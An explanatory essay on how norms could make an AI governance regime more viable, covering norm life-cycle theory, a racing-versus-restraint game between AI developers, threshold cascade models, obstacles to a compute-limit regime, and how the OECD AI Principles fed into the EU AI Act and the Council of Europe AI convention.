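# How norms can be shifted to make an AI governance regime more viable over time

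## What a norm is and how it can make a regime viable

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, company policies and shared expectations that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is new, and much of it is voluntary. More ambitious proposals, such as international inspection of data centres or a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train one model, have so far lacked the support they need from governments and companies. That support can change, as it did for votes for women and protection for the wounded in war, which also once seemed eccentric. Political scientists have spent decades studying how such ideas became conduct that governments expect of one another.

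### Norms, regimes and law

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, emphasise the word "appropriate". People recognise a norm because breaking it draws disapproval, while following it earns praise or, once everybody takes it for granted, no reaction.

Nobody can observe a norm directly, but people who break one tend to explain themselves, and their explanations are evidence that the norm exists. If a company releases a powerful model without outside testing, outside testing is probably a norm if the company publishes three pages of reasons, and probably not if it says nothing and nobody complains. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from behaviour, since a state may breach a real norm or behave well for reasons of its own. A norm also need not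 be good. Slaveholders and many of their neighbours thought slavery was proper, and the institution depended on that belief.

A norm is one part of a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one issue area. A treaty to limit AI training would contain all four. Its principle would be a belief about cause and effect, for instance that training ever larger models may produce systems nobody can control. Its norm would be an obligation on developers not to train such systems. A rule would express that obligation as a numerical limit, and a decision-making procedure would determine who may change the limit.

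AI has no single regime of this sort. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. It cites a Council of Europe inventory that lists 154 initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations.

These arrangements range from hard law to soft law. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, interprets and applies. An arrangement becomes softer as any of these features weakens. In a narrower sense, soft law means written commitments that are not legally binding, such as principles, declarations and codes of conduct. Scholars had reached no consensus about soft law when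 Guzman and Meyer (2010) wrote *International Soft Law*, but states, firms and activists often prefer it to hard law. Some soft commitments later become binding law, which lawyers call hardening. A norm can exist without being written down, and many texts do not reflect one.

### Four parts of viability

A regime is viable to the extent that governments and companies will adopt it, comply with it, let others verify their compliance, and keep it in force under real political conditions. A treaty can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. In a survey of research on environmental and other regimes, Levy, Young and Zürn noted that scholars had moved from asking how regimes form to asking what makes them effective.

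Consent is the agreement of those the regime would bind. Reluctant governments seldom consent unless refusing would hurt them. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that citizens judge their own government partly by what other countries say about it, so a government that does not follow a widely accepted norm may lose support at home as well as abroad.

Companies can agree to a code and later stop complying with it. *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli 2024) gives the example of Twitter, which announced in May 2023 that it would leave the European Union's voluntary code of practice on misinformation. The EU had kept the code voluntary to avoid scaring off the large platforms, at the risk that they would follow it only as long as they liked.

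Verification means outsiders can tell whether members comply. It depends on technology and on what governments will tolerate. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspection of AI sites today. But in *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

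Norms can also help a regime survive a change of government. A regime that depends on one leader's enthusiasm may last no longer than that leader's term. It has better prospects when the civil servants, engineers and lawyers who stay in their posts see its requirements as part of doing their jobs properly.

Negotiators often have to trade off winning governments' consent against being able to verify compliance. Vague wording is easy for governments to accept but gives inspectors nothing to check, while a strict inspection clause can drive away the governments whose conduct matters most.

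### What disapproval does to the incentives

A small game with invented payoffs shows how a norm might change behavior. Two AI developers each choose whether to race ahead or show restraint, for example by delaying a training run until outsiders have tested the previous model. Suppose a norm against racing takes hold, and any developer that races loses 1.5 from its payoff through disapproval, as staff resign, customers leave and other governments protest.

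| Choices | Payoffs without the norm | Payoffs with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3.5 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0.5 each |

Without the norm, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the rival does. Racing yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 they would get from mutual restraint.

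The norm changes one of those comparisons. If a developer's rival restrains, restraining now yields 4 and racing yields 3.5. Mutual restraint is therefore now an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because if the rival races, racing yields 0.5 and restraining yields 0. The norm alone will therefore not stop developers who start out racing.

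Each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the probability that one developer assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which simplifies to 3p + 0.5. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing when 4p ≥ 3p + 0.5, or p ≥ 0.5. A developer who thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to show restraint will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both held back.

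The same algebra works for any level of disapproval d. Racing is worth 3p + 2 − d, so restraint is the better choice once p reaches 2 − d. If d is below 1, no amount of trust is enough. If d is above 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, every extra 0.1 of disapproval lowers the confidence a developer needs by ten percentage points.

Verification supports the norm in two ways. It gives each side better grounds for trusting the other, which raises p, and it makes the threat of disapproval credible, because nobody can censure a breach they don't know about. If outsiders detect only 60% of secret racing, the expected penalty drops from 1.5 to 0.9, and a developer certain of its rival's restraint would earn 4.1 by cheating, compared with 4 by showing restraint. With these payoffs, outsiders must detect at least two-thirds of secret racing for the norm to remove that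 developer's incentive to cheat.

The game probably overstates a young norm's effect by subtracting 1.5 from every racer's payoff, even when both race. People do not readily blame a firm for doing what all its competitors do. If they disapprove only of a developer who races alone, the payoff from mutual racing returns to 2 each and the required confidence rises from 50% to 80%. This higher threshold explains the appeal of a conditional commitment, a promise to act if specified others act too, which spares the first mover the risk of ending up with 0.

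### How a norm spreads among states

The game takes the disapproval as given. Finnemore and Sikkink propose that it arises through a norm's life cycle, which has three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

New norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that try to persuade others to adopt them. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant's experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to promote the first Geneva Convention. Military commanders of the time treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his allies had to convince them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain why such campaigners act without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. Norm entrepreneurs rely mainly on persuasion,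 much of which involves describing a familiar practice in words that make it look wrong. They also need a platform, either their own organisation or a standing body such as the United Nations, whose usual ways of working then influence the norm. Some deliberately violate accepted standards of behaviour, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences and refused to pay taxes.

At this stage, governments seldom act without pressure at home. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote unless a strong domestic movement demanded it. Twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls conference in the United States. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries where nobody was pressing for it.

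Finnemore and Sikkink use "tipping point" for the level of support after which others adopt a norm largely because many already have. They concluded from the studies then available that it rarely comes before about one-third of all states have adopted the norm, which fits both suffrage and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. They offered this as a tentative hypothesis, and it is best read as a rough pattern drawn from a few cases.

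Counting states can mislead, because some matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, though a state may also be critical because of its moral standing. France and Britain were critical to the first Geneva Convention. For advanced AI, the obvious candidates are the United States and China, which Barnett describes as the primary actors in AI development. Sixty governments with no large developer in their countries could endorse a limit on training without delaying any frontier model.

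After the tipping point, the norm spreads rapidly through the remaining states in a norm cascade. It spreads mainly through socialisation. Governments that have adopted the norm, international organisations and campaign networks praise states that conform and censure those that hold out, sometimes adding rewards or sanctions. States respond because they want legitimacy and want to belong, and because their leaders like to be well thought of. Writing the norm into specific international rules usually helps, because the rules define what counts as a violation and how others will respond. It isn't essential, since suffrage cascaded in most of the world without it.

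Internalisation is the stage at which people take the norm for granted and seldom debate it. Few people now question, for example, whether medical staff deserve protection in war. Much of this happens through professions, because training teaches doctors, soldiers and economists what to value as well as what to know, and bureaucracies then hire them. Repetition also helps. This stage matters most for whether a norm survives a change of government, since an incoming minister can cancel a policy more easily than change a profession's habits.

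Many norms never reach a tipping point. The campaign for temperance didn't reach one, even though some of its supporters also helped win votes for women. Other norms weaken when actors openly breach them, reinterpret them or withdraw from them. The three-stage model has no separate stage for this process, which is called norm erosion.

Research reviewed by Finnemore and Sikkink suggests that clear and specific norms do better than complicated ones. Norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people also spread easily, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short. A norm against AI tools that directly injure identifiable people should therefore spread more easily than one against training a model that might, some steps later, help build a dangerous successor.

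### Why a cascade can stop at one

Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that scholars had no theoretical account of why norms tip, though a candidate had existed for twenty years. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) assigned each person in a group a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. It is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks, so two people can have the same threshold for quite different reasons.

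Suppose ten governments are considering an agreement on testing AI models. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others that must join before it will. The first government's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, the third's is 2, and so on up to the tenth, whose threshold is 9. The first government joins unprompted, which brings in the second. Once those two are members, the third joins, and so on until all ten have joined.

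If the second government had a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first would still join, but every other government would be waiting for at least two members, so the agreement would stop there. Membership would fall from ten to one, although the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter's original example was a crowd of 100 potential rioters with thresholds from 0 to 99, in which the same change left one person breaking windows. An observer would describe the crowd that rioted as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are nearly identical.

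*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach everyone in a group of N: at every level of membership L from zero to N − 1, more than L actors must have a threshold of L or less. The altered group of ten fails this condition at L = 1, because only one government has a threshold of 1 or less.

A campaigner can use this condition to decide which governments to focus on. In the stalled group, persuading the tenth government to accept a threshold of 5 would achieve nothing. Getting one of the two governments that are waiting for two members to join early, perhaps with money or a security guarantee, would bring in all the others. The model also shows that a regime can fail to start even when every government is keen to join. If all ten had a threshold of 1, each would wait for another to join first. *A research agenda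 for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) makes the same point about real groups, in which those who move early are often worse off for it even when everyone has reason to change.

Real cascades may be less brittle than this. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated actors occasionally deviate from their thresholds, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. Much of the sensitivity to small gaps disappeared, because someone eventually joined early and bridged the gap. But their groups had at least 100 members, and the effect grew with group size. The world has only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a single gap could matter a great deal.

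### Committed minorities in the laboratory

Historical cases cannot show what would have happened with a few more or fewer supporters. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) set out to vary that number. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired members at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Players earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own partner's choice and did not know the size of their group. Every group soon settled on one name.

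The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, these committed minorities made up less than 25% of the total, and the established name survived. By the final round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the alternative. In the other five groups, the minority was 25% or larger, and most of the population adopted the new name every time. With minorities of 25 to 27%, uptake was between 72 and 100%. The largest minority to fail was 21%, and in one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

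Other work finds a similar threshold. Simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* produced no spread when the committed minority was below 19% and fast spread when it was above 25%. Between those values, spread was delayed by an amount that depended on how many trend-seekers the population contained. The range is 20 to 30% according to a literature summary in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), with the exact figure depending on social structure and on how people think and remember.

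Applying the 25% figure to AI policy would be a mistake. Centola and colleagues warn that it is not a universal value, and their players had no stake in which name prevailed, whereas racing developers have a stake in the outcome. In the two-developer game, racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does until disapproval reaches 1, and up to that point a committed minority of restrained developers would lose ground. The game resembles the naming experiment only when disapproval is above 1, where there are two stable outcomes and a possible jump between them. The experiments support the claim that conventions can flip suddenly under pressure from a minority, but they provide little evidence about how large the minority must be when its opponents profit from the old convention.

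The experiment in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) comes somewhat closer, because participants had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the penalty for standing out. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high and harmful norms persisted, which suggests that disapproval can protect a norm of racing as well as a norm of restraint.

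### Power, rivals and speed

Some scholars doubt that norms do much to affect how states treat each other. Krasner describes a structural school that dismisses regimes as "at best ineffectual" and holds that power and interest decide the outcome. On this view, a norm of restraint in AI would last only while Washington and Beijing both found it convenient. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, replied that regimes exist in many areas of world politics, which is at least an apparent anomaly for a theory of pure power. The history of women's suffrage does not fit that theory well either, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland led and the more powerful United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

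No country lost a military advantage by extending suffrage, however, whereas a country might lose one by showing restraint in AI. START is the better comparison, but that agreement arguably suited both superpowers. The evidence shows that norms can spread without great powers in the lead, but not that disapproval will stop a great power from doing something it badly wants to do. Likewise, a penalty of 1.5 was enough in the game because the payoff from racing alone was only 1 higher than the payoff from mutual restraint. If the payoff from racing alone had been 8, the penalty would have had to be at least 4.

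Opponents can be norm entrepreneurs too. Finnemore and Sikkink write that a new norm never enters a "normative vacuum". A call for restraint in AI competes with the belief that a country has a duty to stay ahead of its rivals, or that delay withholds cures from the sick. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against limits, perhaps using their own persuasive systems. Modelling in *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* suggests that organised opposition can prevent a cascade. In the model, a large enough committed group can tip the whole network only while the share of people firmly committed to the rival opinion is below a critical value. Above that value there is no tipping point, and extra supporters bring only gradual gains.

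That is discouraging for anyone counting on a sudden shift, but gradual gains still matter, and campaigners can also try to reduce opposition. Activists against female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because male circumcision is often viewed positively. They won more adherents when they renamed the practice and presented it as violence against women, which linked it to human rights norms that many governments already accepted.

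The objection most specific to AI is Baronchelli's argument that AI evolves much faster than norms normally form. Baronchelli describes three ways norms arise and the problems with each. Governments can legislate, but they have to guess what the technology will do next. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns and required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of them, and it stayed in force for 31 years. Informal institutions such as journals and universities react at once, but they write rules for current tools and copy whichever institution moved first or has the most prestige. Norms can also emerge spontaneously as people adjust to one another, but several alternatives may compete for a long time before one wins abruptly, with little warning and no guarantee that it is the best.

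Finnemore and Sikkink suspected that norm change was accelerating. Women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge as a norm and another forty to cascade, while the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years, which is still a very long time in AI.

Norms can change at different speeds depending on who promotes them. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,541 shifts in linguistic convention over two centuries and found that change started more slowly when it came from speakers themselves than when an authority or an informal institution promoted the new form. Linguistic conventions are very different from arms control, but governments have led norm change in other areas too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when changes in formal rules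 sometimes led changes in what communities expected about social distancing.

Early government action therefore partly addresses Baronchelli's worry about speed but makes the worry about bad rules more serious. Baronchelli adds that hasty laws, passed without a well-informed public debate, could erode citizens' trust in the institutions that pass them. Rules about procedure, such as a duty to report incidents or admit outside testers, should stay useful longer than rules tied to one model's abilities.

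### Political obstacles and technical ones

If norms take years to develop, it matters which obstacles to a regime can still be removed by then. Barnett examines this for a demanding regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime infeasible and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse, or almost impossible to reverse.

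Five of the fifteen obstacles are political. Barnett rates three of these as reversible: the influence of AI companies, the refusal of states to accept international verification, and a lack of deterrence and enforcement. Barnett rates the other two, society's growing dependence on AI and geopolitical change such as a more multipolar world or a war between the United States and China, as difficult to reverse, and none as almost impossible. The political obstacles are the ones that a change of norms can affect. A government that rejects inspectors this year may admit them later if its leaders come to fear an uncontrolled AI race more than the intrusion.

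The ten technical developments look much harder to reverse. Barnett considers only one reversible, the subversion of chip monitoring. Four are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and training methods that split one run across many small sites. Five are almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, new and more efficient approaches to AI, and the development, release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

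Better algorithms make AI development harder to monitor over time. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If nothing else changed, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years at the low estimate, or about three in two years at the high estimate. Governments can monitor a hall of 10,000 chips, but even with a treaty they will not find every group of three, and researchers cannot unlearn a method once they have published it.

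A government that deleted a dangerous model would have no way to prove it to a rival. The weights of the largest open models, the numbers that training produces and a model runs on, take up only about one terabyte, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on different machines. Once a dangerous model exists, restraint would therefore require monitoring every cluster able to run it, even one with perhaps only a few chips, instead of the few sites able to train one.

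Technical change also affects politics. As the monitored clusters get smaller, inspections must become more intrusive, and states become more likely to refuse them. A norm that could have supported a tolerable regime one year may have to support a much harsher one a few years later. Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends inexpensive steps now: tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and opening talks between the United States and China. These steps don't require governments to agree that AI development should stop, but they would keep that option open for leaders who might later want it.

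The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and a rating of "reversible" does not mean that reversal would be easy. They also apply to a regime that must catch nearly every violation. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring of training may matter less where governance relies on legal liability, or on companies reporting results under their safety frameworks. These are published policies that state which AI capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Such lighter arrangements require less from governments and can tolerate more untracked hardware, but in Barnett's view they also provide considerably less assurance, and so less safety.

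## The OECD AI Principles: how voluntary principles entered binding law

One of these lighter arrangements is a set of ten principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies and sets common standards. The OECD has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, yet the European Union's AI Act and the first international treaty on AI both use its definition of an AI system, with small changes. The principles are therefore a good test of whether voluntary principles develop into binding law or whether governments adopt them to avoid it.

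### A year from committee to ministers

An OECD committee decided in May 2018 to convene an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. National delegates turned its final paper into a draft, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

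A month later, at a summit in Osaka, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members, so the United States and China, the two states most critical to advanced AI, had now both approved much the same language. But welcoming a text is a weaker act than adhering to it, which non-members can also do. China had not adhered by December 2023, when the 46 adherents were the OECD's 38 members and eight non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024).

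An even larger group of countries adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The group consisted of all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The United States was not among them because it had left the agency, and it did not rejoin until 2023.

### What the governments promised

Five of the OECD's ten principles are for everyone who builds or operates AI: inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The other five are recommendations that governments invest in AI research, develop the data and computing infrastructure it needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with one another.

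The OECD AI Principles are not legally binding. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments and expects adherents to "do their best" to carry them out.

Many governments could agree to the principles because half the text endorsed things most of them already planned to do, such as investing in AI and training workers. The drafters also presented safety as good for business. The preamble describes trustworthiness as "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so a finance ministry and a human rights ministry could both support the text for their own reasons. Where a principle might have been burdensome, the drafters softened it. For example, developers should explain what lay behind a system's decision, but only "where feasible and useful". In the trade-off between consent and verification, the drafters almost entirely favoured consent. The principles prohibit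 no use of AI and set no numerical limit, so it would be difficult to show that any government had broken them.

Voluntary texts are also easy to update because parliaments don't have to ratify the changes. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and revised the principles in May 2024. The new version covers deliberate misuse and false information, and it calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

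### One definition in three texts

A law's definition of AI determines which systems it covers, and lawmakers who use the same definition can more easily recognise each other's rules. The EU and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, were both drafting AI rules when the OECD revised its definition. The main differences between successive texts are small and fit in a table.

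| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Environments | Infers outputs from input | Adaptiveness after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | real or virtual | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| European Parliament's draft AI Act, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | physical or virtual | not mentioned | not mentioned |
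| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | the same, plus content | physical or virtual | yes | systems vary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | the same, plus content | physical or virtual | yes | a system may adapt |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | the same, plus content | physical or virtual | yes | systems vary |

The convention's drafters took their definition of AI from the OECD's revised text, as the Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report. They chose it for the quality of the OECD's work and because common terms would help countries apply different AI instruments consistently. The evidence that the AI Act also drew on the OECD's text is nearly as strong. Two days after the OECD changed its definition, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) relayed a press report that the new wording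 would inform the EU's, and the final act contains all the OECD's main additions.

The borrowing seems to have gone both ways, however. *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) compares the OECD's old and new definitions with the European Parliament's draft. The Parliament's text included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" in June 2023, five months before the OECD's did. The Parliament had also proposed to align the act closely with the work of international organisations, and the OECD gave alignment with other international processes as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical". The two bodies may have copied each other or drawn on the same circulating drafts. The OECD's revision also included language about inference, input, content and adaptiveness that the Parliament's version lacked. Karathanasis credits the OECD's new definition to Stuart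 Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

The shared definition shows that the OECD supplied wording for the law, but not whether it also prompted lawmakers to legislate. The European Parliament had asked for legislation on robotics in 2017, two years before the principles existed. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, argues that soft law is becoming hard law, but traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and rights to the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, rather than to the OECD principles. Two groups of experts who read the same research and worry about the same harms will produce similar lists without either group influencing the other. The AI Act's basic structure, which bans some uses and places heavier duties on others it classes as high-risk, has no counterpart in the OECD's text.

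A broad definition creates no legal obligations for countries that adhere to the OECD principles, but under the AI Act the same wording can determine whether a company owes its customers documentation, testing and human oversight. The definition began to apply in the EU on 2 February 2025, together with the act's first prohibitions. Four days later the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), they exclude basic data processing, classical heuristic systems and simple prediction systems. The guidelines are not binding, as National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of "Artificial Intelligence (AI) System" Definition* (2025) points out, but companies now consult them to find out what the act covers.

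### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe began work on its treaty in 2019, the year the OECD adopted its principles. All 46 member states took part in the drafting, along with the EU and non-member states including the United States, Canada and Japan. Another 68 representatives of companies, universities and civil society were also involved. The treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

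By late October 2026 the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A signature generally signals an intention to join, and ratification is the step that binds. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to a law-journal article with the same title. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The first binding treaty on AI was therefore not yet in force seven years after the work began.

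Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed the treaty, and their four ratifications would meet the remaining threshold for it to enter into force. None of them has a large AI developer, so this could happen without changing how any frontier company operates. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified. China did not take part in the negotiations.

Ratifying the Council of Europe (2024) treaty would add some obligations that no OECD adherent has promised to meet. Each party must ensure that people whose human rights are significantly affected by an AI system can complain to an authority, and must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

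But the negotiators left the parties wide discretion. National defence falls outside the convention, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and most research on unreleased systems is exempt. Governments must apply the convention to their own use of AI, but they can choose how to cover private companies. They may apply its principles and obligations to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU has declared that it will cover companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed.

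A party may also rely on laws it had before it joined. The explanatory report even accepts "non-legally binding measures" and guidance among the ways a government can meet its obligations. The convention's parties will report to one another within two years of joining and periodically after that, but no court will rule on their compliance. Abbott and Snidal describe hard law as binding, precise and interpreted by a third party. By their account, the convention has binding force but little precision or third-party interpretation.

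### How soft law can prepare the way

Supporters of starting with voluntary principles give a plausible account of how they lead to law. Negotiators save time by using terms already agreed, and the convention's drafters confirm this part of the account. Joining requires little, so reluctant governments take part, and their membership makes the next government more willing to join. Reporting shows which governments are falling behind. Officials who attend the meetings learn the subject and later write the legislation.

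Joining the OECD principles required little of governments, which certainly helped membership. The principles took about a year to negotiate and had 46 adherents within five years, while the convention took five years to negotiate and had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. In Granovetter's terms, almost every government has a low threshold for making a promise that requires little of it. Adherence is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would support more demanding commitments, such as inspections or limits on training.

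Reporting has produced a lot of information, mostly about what governments do. The OECD asks national contact points twice a year to describe their AI policies. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD takes these numbers as evidence that governments are implementing the principles, but they probably also reflect the large growth in interest in AI since 2017, which would have led many governments to write strategies anyway. A government can also add an entry to the database without any company changing how it tests a model. Some adherents asked the OECD for better monitoring, including benchmarks, which suggests that they too saw a difference between counting policies and measuring compliance.

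UNESCO's system has a similar limit. Its members must report periodically on how they carry out its recommendation, but Pasqua notes that they face no legal sanction if they do little.

How much the meetings taught officials is less clear. The OECD has had a dedicated working party on AI governance since 2022, and it sent representatives to the convention's negotiations. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they drew on the principles in their national strategies. Yet in a questionnaire sent in December 2023, more than four years after ministers adopted the principles, some adherents still named limited knowledge of AI as an obstacle to applying them. Their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures.

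### How soft law can take the place of legislation

Voluntary principles can delay the binding law they were supposed to prepare for if they relieve enough of the pressure to pass it. A minister who faces public concern about AI can endorse a set of principles and point to them when someone asks for a law. Companies can do the same with an ethics charter.

Vague language makes this easier. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, analysed 47 international AI governance texts and found that they converged on safety, fairness and a "human-centric" approach. Part of the agreement came from nominalisation, which turns actions into nouns. Governments that disagree about a rule such as "Developers must tell applicants why a system rejected them" can all support "transparency", because the noun doesn't specify who owes what to whom. Qiu and Cheng conclude that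 such wording creates surface-level consensus but makes the texts harder to enforce. They left out the AI Act because of its length, so their study cannot show how much clearer the most important binding law is.

Several adherents to the OECD principles told the OECD that they also needed regulation to deal with AI's risks. This counts against the most cynical version of the argument, that adherents regarded the principles as a substitute for regulation. However, officials can sincerely want a law that their ministers never propose.

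Governments that accepted the principles took very different approaches to regulating AI. Australia published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019 and still had no AI-specific law when it issued another set of voluntary practices in October 2025. Japan passed an act in 2025 to promote AI research and use, but continued to rely on existing laws and non-binding guidelines for much of its AI governance. The EU, whose OECD members had accepted the same principles, passed a long and detailed regulation. The shared principles therefore cannot explain why some legislated and others did not. The European Parliament had pressed for legislation since 2017, and the EU had a strong interest in preventing 27 different sets of national rules in its single market. Nobody knows whether Australia would have passed a law without the OECD principles, so its record does not prove that voluntary principles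 took the place of law either.

The G7's Hiroshima process came closer to regulating what companies do. G7 leaders started it in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, and by 30 October they had a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare companies and ask why one does not mention a precaution that another reports.

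Such reporting could prepare companies for binding rules, since a firm that has documented its testing once will find it easier to do so for a regulator. The convention's drafters took the Hiroshima code into account, and the EU later produced its own code of practice for general-purpose models to help companies comply with the AI Act. But the Hiroshima scheme is voluntary, and no inspector checks the answers, so a developer with something to hide can answer vaguely or stay out. In the game between two developers, published answers might make each more confident that the other is showing restraint, but only to the extent that it believes the other's answers.

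### When binding law softens

The AI Act shows that the process may not end with a binding law, although both accounts treat it as the end. The act entered into force in August 2024 with a staggered timetable. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready.

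The Commission also proposed to change a rule that had, since February 2025, required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Under the proposal, the Commission and national governments would instead encourage companies to train these staff, which is close to what the OECD principles had originally asked of governments. Because the EU relies on the AI Act to apply the Council of Europe convention to companies, any delay to the act also delays part of what the EU offers under the convention.

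The proposal is evidence that passing a law does not by itself make a norm secure. The Commission drafted the AI Act and defended it through three years of negotiations, then proposed loosening parts of it within sixteen months of its entry into force. Companies deciding how much to spend on compliance could see that the deadlines might move.

The change was sharper in the United States. An executive order in January 2025 made American leadership in AI the priority, and another in December 2025 aimed to limit individual states' power to regulate it. The country remained an OECD member and an adherent to the principles. The principles survived the change of government more easily than a stricter agreement would have, because they required so little that the new administration had no need to withdraw.

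## Company safety frameworks: how industry practice became a legal duty

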